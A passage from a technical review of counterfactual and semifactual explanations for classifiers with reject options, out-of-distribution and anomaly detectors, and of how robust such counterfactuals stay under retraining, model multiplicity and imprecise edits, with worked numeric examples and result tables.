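They tested it with three kinds of classifier and a score called credibility, which comes from conformal prediction. The credibility of a label depends on its strangeness, which is the highest probability of any other label minus the probability of this one. If a classifier gives three labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the strangeness of the first is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. If 8 of 99 held-out examples were at least this strange with their true labels, the credibility is 8 / (99 + 1) = 0.08. The system rejects the input if every label's credibility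 is below the threshold.

Credibility depends entirely on the classifier's probabilities, so it too can be high for an unfamiliar input.

The edits changed few features, with averages between 0.5 and 1.4. Averages below 1 mean that some recorded edits changed nothing. The edits' recall was only 4% to 50%, while the lists of important features had higher recall, from 18% to 58%, and were usually longer. Artelt and colleagues attribute the difference to the search for sparse edits, and also suspect that the tree isn't sensitive enough to the noise.

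The tree can also be wrong. For one classifier on the fibrosis data, it predicted rejection for only 31% of the inputs that the real system had rejected. The reported results don't include how often the real system accepted the edited inputs, which matters more to a user. One further query for each edited input would show whether the system accepts it.

*L2loRe*, by Punzi, Pellungrini and Giannotti, reverses the order and uses counterfactuals to decide what to reject. The method finds the nearest input that the classifier would label differently and rejects the original if the two are too close. The same counterfactual then explains the rejection by showing which small change would have altered the answer. On data about reoffending, accuracy rose from 72% to 83% on the cases the method kept, but it rejected 60% of all cases. Like the boundary distance, the distance to the counterfactual finds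 only ambiguous inputs. In the earlier example on a line, the input at −30 would count as very certain because it is far from the decision boundary at 5.

### "Even if" explanations

A counterfactual shows a change that would have altered the outcome. In *Even if*, Artelt and Hammer (2022) proposed showing changes that would have left the outcome the same, which philosophers and psychologists call semifactuals. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that it would have refused the loan even if she had earned $500 more a month.

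Artelt and Hammer describe two ways to use such a statement. It can show people where effort would be wasted, especially alongside a counterfactual that suggests something better. It can also discourage them from challenging a decision by suggesting that nothing would help, which Artelt and Hammer call a kind of "evil" use.

The search looks for an edited input that the system still rejects but whose certainty is no lower than the original's. Unlike a counterfactual search, it rewards large edits, because an applicant learns very little from "even if you had earned one dollar more". It also penalises edits that change too many features. To produce several explanations, it runs repeatedly and penalises features it has already used.

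Rewarding large edits can produce misleading explanations. On the earlier line, the input at 4 has a score of 0.385. An input at 25 has a score of 0.47, so the classifier rejects it too, and "even if the value had been 25" is a valid explanation. But it wrongly suggests that the classifier would reject every value between 4 and 25, when it would accept anything between 6.34 and 23.66. It would be safer to report a range in which the classifier rejects every value, such as 3.7 to 6.3. Artelt and Hammer also acknowledge that their method doesn't check whether the edited inputs are realistic.

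They tested it on the same four datasets, with three explanations for each rejected input. Most explanations changed about one feature. The search usually met its conditions, but for one simple classifier it met them in only 40% of cases on the fibrosis data and 49% on the pregnancy data.

Recall of the noisy features was between 8% and 21%. Artelt and Hammer regard low recall as a good sign here, because an "even if" explanation should change features that don't matter. However, any explanation that changes few features will have low recall. On the breast tumour data, each explanation changed about 4% of the features, so features picked at random would have a recall of about 4% for one explanation and 12% for three together. The measured recall of 8% to 9% lies between these figures, so it is hard to tell whether the search avoided the true causes.

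Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2023) returned to explanations of rejection that work for any model. Their framework, presented in *I do not know! but why?*, includes both counterfactuals and semifactuals.

Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues (2024) take a more rigorous approach in *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option*. They look for a set of features whose current values provably guarantee the rejection, whatever values the other features take. No feature can be removed from the set without losing the guarantee, but a different set might be smaller, and Fernandes and Rocha find the smallest one.

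Suppose three features a, b and c each lie between 0 and 1, and a linear classifier computes the score 5a + b − c − 2.5. It answers "yes" above 2 and "no" below −2, and rejects everything in between. An input at (0.5, 0.2, 0.9) scores −0.7. With a fixed at 0.5, the score is b − c, which always lies between −1 and 1. So a = 0.5 alone guarantees rejection, even if b and c had any other values. Lowering a below 0.24 while keeping b and c the same would change the result to "no".

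Finding the smallest set is hard in theory when there are many features, because each new feature doubles the number of possible sets. In practice, Fernandes and Rocha's method took less than 6 milliseconds per rejected input on nine of their ten datasets. On images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, it took 0.17 seconds, compared with about 65 seconds for the earlier linear-programming method. Sets for rejected inputs tend to be larger than sets for accepted ones, because they have to keep the score within two limits instead of beyond one. The guarantee requires a linear score and a known range for every feature.

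## 2022–2026: explaining out-of-distribution and anomaly detectors

A classifier that can reject inputs still chooses from a fixed list of classes, while out-of-distribution and anomaly detectors are built for the broader task of judging whether an input resembles the training data at all. Their developers usually have few or no examples of what the detector should reject, and an input can be unfamiliar in several ways at once. Since 2022, researchers have adapted counterfactual searches to these detectors, and some of the resulting edits have exposed faults in the detectors.

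### Changing one group of features at a time

*Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples* divides an input's features into those that distinguish the training classes and those that don't. In a photograph, the object usually belongs to the first group and the background to the second. An input is "near" out-of-distribution if only its class-distinguishing features are unusual, and "far" if both groups are.

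Suppose a shape classifier trained on red triangles and blue circles rejects a purple hexagon. Changing the colour gives a blue hexagon, which is still unfamiliar but less so. Then changing the shape gives a blue circle, which is like the training data. Changing both at once would not show how much the colour and the shape each contributed to the rejection.

In the example, every triangle is red and every circle is blue, so colour separates the classes as well as shape does, and the method would have no basis for treating colour and shape differently. The example would work better if both shapes came in both colours.

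Keshtmand and colleagues carry out the idea as follows:

1. Combine the original features into new ones, called principal components, that capture most of the variation in the data.
2. Look for a small group of components that predicts the class well and leaves behind components that predict it badly. The measure is entropy, which with two equally common classes is 0 if a component reveals the class and 1 if it reveals nothing.
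3. Fit bell-shaped distributions to the training data, separately for each group.
4. Edit the input until its values in one group are probable, and then do the same for the other group.

The first test used artificial data with two classes, centred on (−3, 0) and (3, 0), each with a standard deviation of about 0.7 in both directions. The horizontal component has an entropy of 0.002 and the vertical one has an entropy of 1. An unfamiliar input at (0, 2) is 2.8 standard deviations from either class's centre vertically and 4.2 horizontally. The first edit moves it down to the level of the classes, and the second moves it sideways into one of them.

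They then compared the method with three older searches on five small datasets. The table shows the results for the best of the three overall, the prototype-guided search of Van Looveren and Klaise. The size of an edit is the sum of its absolute changes. AUROC here measures how well a score separates the edited inputs from real ones.

| Data | Edit size, two-step | Edit size, prototype | AUROC, two-step | AUROC, prototype |
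|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 11.8 | **10.6** | 86% | 99% |
| Diabetes | **3.9** | 5.3 | 5% | 36% |
| Heart | **8.9** | 10.5 | 38% | 38% |
| Thyroid | **3.6** | 9.7 | 31% | 69% |
| Cardio | **10.9** | 21.1 | 92% | 92% |

Keshtmand and colleagues count a lower AUROC as better, but edited inputs are hardest to tell from real ones at 50%. At 5%, the edited diabetes records nearly always looked more typical than real ones, so the edits went well past the boundary. At 86% and 92%, most edited inputs still looked less typical than most real ones, and a detector would probably reject many of them.

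The comparison also favours the two-step method because that method directly raises the probability that Keshtmand and colleagues use to judge realism, whereas the older searches looked for an input that a classifier would put in a particular class.

Removing the split is a better test of the central idea. When Keshtmand and colleagues fitted one distribution to all the components together, the edits became longer on every dataset, including 12% longer on the wine data and three times as long on the thyroid data. Splitting the features therefore seems to help the search find shorter edits, as well as helping the reader.

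On the wine data, making only the class-separating components typical took an edit of size 11.2, while making only the others typical took 2.7. The first edit was larger on all five datasets, which suggests that these inputs were unfamiliar mainly in ways that matter for classification. Another possible reason is that the class-separating group contains more components, since the selection rule tends to fill it. Keshtmand and colleagues added a threshold to limit this tendency.

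The method suits only small tables, because it has to compare many possible groups of components, and each extra component doubles their number.

### Turning one anomaly into several accepted images

A detector may accept quite different kinds of input, and a single counterfactual shows only one of them. Liznerski and colleagues therefore train a generator, a network that receives an image, a target anomaly score and a version number, and draws a new image. They penalise the generator when

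- the detector's score for the new image differs from the target;
- a second network can distinguish the new image from a real one;
- it alters an image that already has the target score;
- it can't restore the original from the new image when given the original's score, which discourages unnecessary changes;
- a third network, which sees the images before and after the edit, can't work out the version number. This forces the versions to differ in a recognisable way.

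After training, the generator produces each counterfactual without a search, but each detector needs a separately trained generator.

The resulting pictures show what several detectors accept as normal. When eights and nines counted as normal, some anomalous digits became eights and others nines. When ships counted as normal, other objects became ships of the same colour, usually on water. A sign marking the end of an 80 km/h limit became a sign imposing that limit, which is about the smallest change that makes it a speed-limit sign.

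The most useful result came from a detector that Liznerski and colleagues deliberately trained on too narrow a set of anomalies. As in their earlier example, red digits and the digit 1 in any colour were normal. A detector trained to separate these from coloured letters reached an AUROC of 98% on the test digits. The narrowly trained detector, which saw only blue anomalies in training, reached 75%.

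The lower figure shows that the second detector misses many anomalies, and the counterfactuals give a clue to which ones. The generator turned a blue zero into roughly normal digits, but it didn't turn a cyan five or a yellow eight into anything normal. If the detector already gives a yellow eight a low anomaly score, the generator can keep the score low without making the digit red or turning it into a one. Liznerski and colleagues conclude that the detector had learned to treat blue as the sign of an anomaly and didn't generalise to other colours.

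This is good evidence that edits can expose a bias, although the researchers already knew about it. A generator can also fail for other reasons, such as poor training, so someone who saw these pictures without knowing the cause should compare the detector's scores for digits of different colours. That would quickly show whether colour affects the scores. The counterfactuals are useful because they give a reason to check colour.

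Liznerski and colleagues tested whether a detector accepts the edited images by measuring how well its score separates them from real normal images. The ideal AUROC is 50%, which means the score does not separate the two. For the detector trained as an ordinary classifier with auxiliary anomalies, the AUROC was 48% on small colour photographs with one normal class and 50% on traffic signs. The method worked less well on plain handwritten digits, where the AUROC was between 72% and 82% for all three detectors tested, so many edited digits still looked anomalous. Liznerski and colleagues suspect this happened because the generator had to make two distinct versions of images that leave little room for variety.

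The weakest explanations were for DSVDD, which learns from normal data alone and scores images by their distance from a fixed centre. Some of its counterfactuals were just copies of the anomalies. On the photographs, DSVDD could hardly tell even unedited anomalies from normal images, with an AUROC of 55%. Edits therefore had little to fix, and the near-ideal AUROC for its counterfactuals, also 55%, is weak evidence that the edits worked.

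An edited image that a detector fully accepts may still lack much of what makes real images normal. Liznerski and colleagues trained new detectors with counterfactuals in place of the normal training images. For the classifier-style detector, the AUROC on traffic signs fell only from 94% to 90%. On photographs with one normal class, it fell from 96% to 59%, even though the original detector had scored those counterfactuals as no more anomalous than real photographs.

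### Six known causes of rejection

As Artelt and colleagues had done for reject options, Pohland and Tomlin tested their explanations on rejections with known causes. They used the German speed-limit signs and images of a simulated lunar landscape. For each set, they collected 100 rejected images for each of six causes: brightness, contrast, saturation, noise, pixelation, and an unfamiliar object. The unfamiliar objects in the lunar images were astronauts and human-made structures. The speed-limit set used 20 km/h signs, which were not in the classifier's training data.

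They compared five ways to find an accepted image:

- **Pixel search** edits the pixels to raise the competency score and penalises visible change.
- **Feature search** also edits the pixels, but penalises changes in the representation that the classifier uses for its decision.
- **Reconstruction** passes the image once through the autoencoder that forms part of the competency score.
- **Latent search** edits the autoencoder's representation of the image and decodes the result.
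- **Nearest neighbour** finds the ordinary image with the most similar representation and decodes that one instead.

Pohland and Tomlin measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of the representations of two sets of images. If each image were represented by a single number, FID would be the squared difference between the sets' averages plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. For example, if real images average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and edited ones average 8 with a standard deviation of 3, FID is 3² + 2² = 13. Because FID compares whole sets, it doesn't measure the realism of any single image.

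The results for speed-limit signs were as follows. The visible-change column gives the LPIPS distance, which is 0 for identical images.

| Search | Accepted | Visible change | FID | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected originals | 0% | 0 | 29.8 | – |
| Pixel search | 98% | **0.01** | 83.6 | 2.9 |
| Feature search | 96% | 0.02 | 80.1 | 5.4 |
| Reconstruction | 75% | 0.49 | 8.7 | **0.01** |
| Latent search | **100%** | 0.47 | **8.5** | 4.3 |
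| Nearest neighbour | 91% | 0.53 | 9.2 | 0.02 |

The pixel search found an almost invisible edit for nearly every sign, so most of these faulty images lie very close to the decision boundary. The edits made the images less realistic, raising FID from 30 to 84. On the lunar images, the search succeeded only 80% of the time, again with little visible change.

The latent search usually corrected the actual fault. It darkened overexposed signs, removed noise and replaced the unfamiliar 2 in a 20 km/h sign with a digit from a familiar sign. Its edits were much larger, but most of the visible change probably came from decoding the image rather than from the search, since one pass through the autoencoder already produced a change of 0.49. The search raised the success rate from 75% to 100% without increasing the visible change.

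This autoencoder is part of the competency score, so the objection that a separate model supplies the realism is weaker here than for earlier methods. But its decoder produces familiar signs and may change details that had little to do with the low score.

Pohland and Tomlin then asked whether the counterfactuals help identify the cause of a rejection. They gave each rejected image to Llama 3.2, an openly available language model that accepts images, with a description of the training data and the competency score. They checked by hand whether the model named the true cause, first without a counterfactual and then with one from each of the three autoencoder-based methods.

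| Images | No counterfactual | With a counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar landscape | 19% | 35–37% |
| Speed-limit signs | 19% | 29–31% |

The baseline is weaker than its overall accuracy suggests, because without a counterfactual the model correctly identified the fault in 91% to 98% of the pixelated images but in at most 10% of the images with any other fault. A model that always answered "pixelation" would be right 17% of the time overall.

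With a counterfactual, accuracy on noisy images rose from 6% to at least 73% on the lunar set, and from 10% to at least 64% on the signs. Most of the overall improvement came from noisy images. Accuracy on pixelated images fell, and the model almost never identified a 20 km/h sign as unfamiliar, even when the counterfactual showed a different number. It also sometimes reversed the explanation, especially when it had a counterfactual.

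Fine-tuning made a much larger difference. After training on a few thousand images paired with correct explanations, the language model named the cause for 98% of the lunar images and nearly 100% of the signs without any counterfactual. Adding a counterfactual lowered accuracy on the lunar images to about 96%. But fine-tuning, unlike generating counterfactuals, requires a list of possible causes. It also requires many labelled examples of each cause, and this test doesn't show how the model would handle a fault outside the list. The test used an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama that is much weaker than current models, which may be more accurate without fine-tuning.

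### Using the distance to a counterfactual as the score

Stoica and colleagues use counterfactuals to build a detector, whereas the methods so far explain an existing one. Their method starts from earlier findings that unfamiliar inputs tend to lie closer to class boundaries than ordinary inputs do.

Let z be the input's representation at the classifier's second-to-last layer, and let μ be the average of such representations over the training data. For each class y other than the predicted one, the method finds a counterfactual CF(z, y), a nearby representation that the classifier puts in class y. With C classes, the score is

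S = 1 / (C − 1) · Σ ‖CF(z, y) − z‖ / ‖z − μ‖.

The detector rejects inputs with low scores. If the counterfactuals for two other classes are at distances 2 and 4, their mean distance is 3. If the input is at distance 10 from the average, the score is 3 / 10 = 0.3.

Stoica and colleagues tested two quick counterfactual searches. NNCE returns the nearest training example with a different predicted class. NICE starts from the same example but copies only some of its values into the input, which usually gives a closer counterfactual. For each dataset, the table compares the better of the two searches with the best of eight other detectors on each measure. "False acceptances" is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ones.

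| Ordinary images | AUROC, counterfactual distance | AUROC, best other | False acceptances, counterfactual distance | False acceptances, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | **93.5%** | 93.4% | 25.8% | **23.8%** |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | **97.1%** | 82.9% | **13.8%** | 50.5% |
| ImageNet-200 (200 classes) | **92.6%** | 90.2% | **33.6%** | 35.0% |

The CIFAR-10 averages combine very different results. The method accepted only 6% of photographs of house numbers, compared with 19% for the best alternative, but it accepted 49% of photographs of places, compared with 29% for the best alternative.

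On CIFAR-100, it beat every other detector on all four sets of unfamiliar images. Stoica and colleagues suggest that measuring the distance to more boundaries makes the score more accurate. That may only partly explain the result, because using the 25 most probable classes instead of all 100 reduced AUROC by just 0.2 percentage points. Using 25 classes also cut computing time from 8.7 to 2.2 milliseconds per image.

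These counterfactuals cross the boundary between two classes, whereas explaining a rejection requires an edit that crosses the boundary between rejected and accepted inputs. The two edits can point in nearly opposite directions.

Suppose a representation has two values, (a, b), the training average is (0, 0), and the classifier separates two classes by whether a is positive. If the distance to the boundary is measured exactly, the score is the absolute value of a divided by the distance from (a, b) to (0, 0). A detector that accepts scores of at least 0.5 accepts (3, 4), which scores 3 / 5 = 0.6, and rejects (3, 40), which scores about 0.07.

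The nearest point on the class boundary is (0, 40), where the score is 0, so moving the input there would make the rejection firmer. The smallest edit that leads to acceptance moves the input to about (18, 31), away from the class boundary. The detector would also accept (30, 40), which has the same score as (3, 4), 0.6, despite being ten times as far from the average. The class counterfactual shows neither this weakness in the rule nor the large value of b that caused the rejection.

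Stoica and colleagues used searches that return training examples or points built from them, which may be more typical than a point on the boundary. To give users something readable, they show real training images whose representations are near the input's, from both the predicted class and other classes.

Stoica and colleagues demonstrate this with a classifier that learned only the digits 0 to 5. It misread an 8 as a 3, but the 8 was closer to the nearest 2s than to the nearest 3s, and none of the retrieved digits looked much like it. In another case, it misread an oddly written 5 as a 0, and the closest training images were 5s. A user could conclude that the 8 was something new and the 5 was an unusual example of a known digit. These are two selected cases, and the team acknowledges that it hasn't yet measured how useful the explanations are. Comparing an input with real neighbours seems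 sensible, but it doesn't show which change would make the detector accept the input.

### Tables and sensor readings

Another problem is that the scores of some older detectors can jump. *DCFO* (Amico, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) explains rejections made by the Local Outlier Factor, which compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours. A simplified version divides the distance from the input to the nearest training point by that point's distance to its own nearest neighbour, and rejects inputs that score above 1.5.

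Suppose the training points are 0, 1, 2, 10 and 20, and the input is 5.9. The nearest point is 2, which has a neighbour at distance 1, so the score is 3.9 and the detector rejects the input. At 6.1, the nearest point is 10, whose closest neighbour is 8 away, so the score drops to 0.49. A search that follows the slope from 5.9 would move towards 2 and stop at 3.5, missing the edit to 6.1, which is about a twelfth as long. DCFO avoids this by dividing the space into regions where the relevant neighbours stay the same and searching within those regions. In tests on 50 datasets, it found valid counterfactuals more reliably than competing methods, and its counterfactuals were closer to the input.

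In *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2022), Sulem, Donini and colleagues search for accepted versions of an anomalous time series and keep many of those the search passes through. They plot these versions on one chart, coloured by anomaly score, so a user can see how far a spike has to shrink and how quickly the score falls. On one dataset from internet companies, good counterfactuals seemed easier to find for false alarms than for real anomalies.

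Srinivasan, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, explained alarms from sensors on a pump and a truck. On the pump data, their counterfactual search succeeded for 68% of the true alarms and 68% of the false ones, so success didn't indicate whether an alarm was real.

The method first selects the signals that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, then edits only those. It changed about a sixth of the signals, while an ordinary search changed nearly all of them. It succeeded slightly less often than the ordinary search on the pump data (67% against 72% overall) but more often on the truck data (99% against 93%). In one truck example, one of two signals that normally rose and fell together had gone flat. The edit restored the missing movement, which pointed to a broken sensor.

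Srinivasan and colleagues also used the autoencoder's plain reconstruction as a counterfactual. The detector accepted it every time, and they expect it always will because reconstructions resemble the training data. Pohland and Tomlin's reconstructions of speed-limit signs failed a quarter of the time, so acceptance isn't guaranteed with other detectors. Their competency score also depends on the classifier's confidence, which may explain the difference.

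*AR-Pro* (Ji, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model to repair images and sensor readings. A repair should lower the overall anomaly score, improve the faulty part, and leave the rest looking the same and no more anomalous. These conditions require a detector whose score is a sum of scores for individual features, as reconstruction error is. Across three sets of sensor data, detectors accepted 95% of the repairs on average, compared with 3% when the conditions did not guide the diffusion model. On pictures of circuit boards, the unguided model sometimes reversed the board or erased a label.

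AR-Pro also relies on the detector to locate the fault, and it largely preserves the rest of the input. If the detector flags the wrong part of a circuit board, the repair may leave the real defect in place. Someone who knows the board could notice this and realize that the detector had flagged the wrong part, but a novice might trust the repair.

*PUPAE* (Der, Yeh and colleagues, 2024) explains a time-series anomaly by naming a normal example and the distortion that separates the two. It tries operations such as stretching, smoothing and ignoring a short segment, and reports the one that brings the anomaly closest to normal data after penalties for flexible operations. In recordings of insects feeding on plants, one anomaly was 24.6 units from its nearest normal example, ten times the rejection threshold. Stretching it by 9% made it a close match, so the explanation is that the pattern was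 normal but too fast. The method doesn't depend on which detector flagged the anomaly, so it describes how the recording differs from normal data, not necessarily what the detector responded to.

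## 2020–2026: counterfactuals that stop holding

A counterfactual can stop holding if the model changes before someone acts on it, or if the person follows its recommendation only approximately. Most searches look for the smallest successful edit, so their results lie on or just past the decision boundary, with almost no margin for either problem.

The earlier detector accepts (a, b) when 3a + 4b ≥ 10. The shortest edit that gets (0, 0) accepted moves it to (1.2, 1.6), which scores exactly 10. If retraining lowers the weight on a from 3 to 2.9, the score drops to 9.88 and the detector rejects the edited input. It also rejects the input if the weights stay the same but a reaches only 1.1, because the score is then 9.7.

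The survey *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four threats to counterfactuals. The model may change, an equally accurate model may give a different prediction, a person may carry out the edit imprecisely, or the original input may have been slightly different. A slightly different input does not necessarily make a counterfactual invalid, but it can mean that two people with nearly identical inputs get very different advice.

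### When the model is retrained

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, trained a model on one set of data and found counterfactuals for the people it rejected. They then trained the same kind of model on newer or corrected data and counted how many of those counterfactuals the new model rejected. The table shows the share rejected when they used Wachter and colleagues' search.

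| Model | Bail decisions, 1978 then 1980 | German credit, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 4% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | 1% | 37% |
| Boosted trees | 0.5% | 24% |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 0% |

Most of the retrained models were at least as accurate as the old ones. The logistic regression on bail data improved from 94% to 95% accuracy but rejected nearly all the old counterfactuals. No type of model was consistently safe. The larger network was perhaps the safest, but 30% of its counterfactuals failed in a third test, which moved from school data in Jordan to school data in Kuwait.

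Rawal and colleagues also argue mathematically that shorter edits are more likely to fail. Their proof assumes that a longer edit lands further past the boundary on average, but this needn't hold for a particular edit. In the two-feature example, raising a alone to 3.33 is a much longer edit than the shortest one, but it also ends exactly on the boundary. Lowering the weight on a to 2.9 reduces its score to 9.67, so it fails by more than the shorter edit does. A counterfactual's margin past the boundary protects it, and extra length helps only if it increases that margin.

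One remedy is to plan for the worst model change within some limit. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced ROAR, which repeatedly finds the small weight change that would do the most damage to the current edit, then improves the edit against the changed model. On artificial data, counterfactuals from every method failed more often as the data shifted further, but ROAR's failure rate rose more slowly.

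For a linear detector, we can calculate how much longer an edit must be to stay accepted when the weights change. If each weight in the example may change by up to 0.2, the worst case for positive a and b is 2.8a + 3.8b ≥ 10. The shortest edit that satisfies this is (1.26, 1.71). Its length is 2.12 instead of 2, so guaranteeing acceptance under these changes makes the edit 6% longer.

A neural network has too many possible weight changes to check one by one. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) replaces each weight with a range and computes the resulting range of outputs. If even the lowest output means acceptance, the counterfactual is provably valid for every model within those weight ranges. The computed output range can be wider than the true one, so the test may reject a counterfactual that is valid for all of them. The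 paper's method, RNCE, uses this test to choose among training examples near the input.

Such proofs rely on mixed-integer programming, a general technique for optimization problems with yes-or-no choices, but this technique is slow for large networks. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that the best solvers have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware, but that scale remains a serious difficulty.

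### How well the remedies work

Until recently it was hard to compare these methods, because researchers usually tested each one against the kind of change it was built for. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested them all the same way. They trained five small networks on each of four datasets, generated counterfactuals, and checked each counterfactual against 200 altered versions of its network. The eight kinds of alteration included new random starting weights, resampled training data, a different architecture and small random changes to the weights.

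The table gives the results for HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset. The size of an edit is its average absolute change per feature, measured in median absolute deviations.

| Method | Protection | Still valid after the change | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | None | 52% | 0.44 |
| Nearest training example | None | 83% | 0.86 |
| APΔS | Tests against random small weight changes | 95% | **0.36** |
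| ROAR | Worst small weight change | 93% | 0.48 |
| BetaRCE | Agreement among 32 retrained models | 98% | 0.92 |
| RNCE | Proof for a range of weights | 99% | 0.95 |
| RobX | High, steady scores around the counterfactual | **100%** | 0.96 |

RNCE's edits were more than twice as large as the unprotected search's. The nearest training example was almost as far away but failed far more often, so distance alone doesn't explain the difference in failure rates. A stricter setting of RobX increased the size of its edits to 1.37 without any visible gain on this dataset.

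Unusually, APΔS produced edits that were both smaller and much more durable than those of Wachter and colleagues' unprotected search. That search evidently didn't find the smallest edits here, so some durability could be gained without making the edits larger. APΔS did much worse on breast tumour data, where its counterfactuals survived 94% of the small random weight changes but only 11% of the retrainings from new starting weights. Small weight changes are the mildest test in the benchmark. They altered about 1% of the networks' predictions, compared with nearly 5% for resampling the training data.

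Two networks can make similar predictions with very different weights, so a proof about small weight changes guarantees little about ordinary retraining. RNCE's counterfactuals did survive retraining, but Kostrzewa and Zięba point out that the proof doesn't cover it and that another way of retraining could invalidate many of them. When they raised APΔS's limit on weight changes for the tumour data from less than 0.01 to more than 0.6, to match the differences between separately trained networks, it found no counterfactual for any of the inputs they tried.

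The benchmark used only tables of numbers and networks with two layers of 32 neurons, so it's unclear how far the figures apply to image detectors.

Models also change more than once. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) offers a probabilistic guarantee and illustrates it with a model trained on 70% of the data and then updated with another 5%. A lender might make many such updates before an applicant returns. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) argues that even robust counterfactuals stop holding under repeated updates, and proposes repairing them as the model changes. That requires the lender to stay in touch with the applicant, who may already have spent months following the old advice. A lender could instead judge returning applicants with the model that produced their counterfactuals, but it might then have to make loans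 that its newer model rates as too risky.

### When equally accurate models disagree

A developer can often train many models that are about equally accurate, and must choose one to deploy for reasons unrelated to any applicant. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) asked whether a counterfactual from one such model would also be accepted by another. In their experiments, counterfactuals that resembled real data required larger changes than the shortest ones but transferred better between models.

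Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the likely reason in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*. Accurate models have to agree where there are many training examples, but few examples lie between the classes to determine where the boundary goes. The shortest edit tends to end in that gap. Tan and colleagues therefore steer the edit towards regions where examples of the target class are common, which they find by training a classifier with an extra class of random noise. The further an input's score for the target class exceeds its score for noise, the denser the real data should be around it. A strict density requirement makes the models more likely to agree, but it lengthens the edit and can make an acceptable counterfactual impossible to find.

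The other approach is to require agreement from several models directly. Suppose one detector accepts inputs when 3a + 4b ≥ 10 and an equally accurate one accepts them when 4a + 3b ≥ 10. Starting from (0, 0), the shortest edit that the first accepts leads to (1.2, 1.6), which scores only 9.6 on the second. The shortest edit that both accept leads to (1.43, 1.43) and has length 2.02, only 1% longer. But if the applicant can change only b, she has to raise it to 3.33 to satisfy both detectors, a third more than the 2.5 that the first requires.

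Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, used 24 linear models to measure how many applicants in the German credit data could still reach acceptance when every model had to accept them. Each applicant could make an edit of length up to 2 after the features were scaled. An average of 92.5% could gain acceptance from a single model. Only 64.4% could gain it from every model, even with a different edit for each, and 57.2% could do so with one edit for all 24.

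Jabbari's own method starts by giving the models equal weight and finds the edit with the lowest weighted loss. It then shifts weight towards the models on which that edit has the highest loss, and repeats. With a limit of 2, this succeeded for 57.1% of applicants, almost the maximum possible. Raising the limit to 5 increased success to 99.7%.

An edit that barely satisfies all the models used in a search can still fail on others, as can an edit that barely satisfies a single model. Jabbari also tried the edits on 50 new linear models. With a limit of 2 on the German data, the share that every model accepted fell from 57% to 36%. On another credit dataset, it fell from 100% to zero. Of the shortest edits that satisfied 12 neural networks, at most 2% also satisfied all 50 new networks.

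Requiring a margin as well therefore helps. In *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), the user sets the minimum average probability that a group of models must give the target class. Raising this minimum moves the counterfactual away from the boundary, and the user can decide how much extra distance from the original input to accept.

### When someone carries out the edit imprecisely

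The survey by Jiang and colleagues gives the example of a loan applicant told to increase her salary by £5,342.04. She is unlikely to get exactly that raise, and if the counterfactual lies on the boundary, she will be refused again if her raise is a pound short.

A common measure of this risk is the invalidation rate, the share of counterfactuals that fail after small random errors. For the detector 3a + 4b ≥ 10, suppose the errors in a and b are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An edit that stops on the boundary fails half the time. Lengthening it from 2 to 2.1 in the same direction reduces the failure rate to 16%, and lengthening it by 10%, to 2.2, reduces the rate to 2.3%.

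The survey describes PROBE, which lets people choose the invalidation rate they will accept and adds it to the search as a penalty. Other methods use the worst error within a fixed distance instead of the average one. That gives a stronger guarantee but doesn't account for how unlikely the worst error may be, so the edit can be longer than most people need.

A counterfactual with enough margin to absorb an applicant's small errors may still fail when the model is retrained. In a linear model, an error of a given size in a feature shifts the score by the same amount whatever the feature's value, but a change in the feature's weight shifts the score more when that value is large. An applicant with large feature values can therefore be safe against her own errors and still lose the loan after a slight retraining.

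A similar problem occurs when an edited image is saved. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so saving erases any change of less than 0.5, and an edit made up only of such changes disappears.

### When the original input is slightly different

The earlier classifier with prototypes at 0 and 10 rejects values between 3.66 and 6.34 as too uncertain. The nearest accepted value is 3.66 for an input at 4.9 and 6.34 for an input at 5.1. The inputs differ by 0.2, but their counterfactuals differ by 2.68, and one explanation lowers the value while the other raises it.

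*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) measures this instability as the expected distance between an input's counterfactual and the counterfactuals of slightly altered copies. A better optimizer wouldn't remove the instability in the example, because both counterfactuals are correct. As the inputs approach 5 from either side, the distance between them shrinks towards zero, but the distance between their counterfactuals doesn't.

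Instability also makes discrimination easier to hide. According to the survey, Slack and colleagues showed in 2021 that a developer can train a network so that counterfactuals consistently require smaller changes for one group of people than for another. To make this harder, they suggested starting the search from random points, using fewer features in the search, or training a smaller model.

*Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) proposes reporting several different counterfactuals. In the example, both inputs would then get the pair 3.66 and 6.34. This makes the explanation longer, but nobody has to make a larger change than before. For the input at 4.9, the closest counterfactual is still 1.24 away, and the extra one is 1.44 away.

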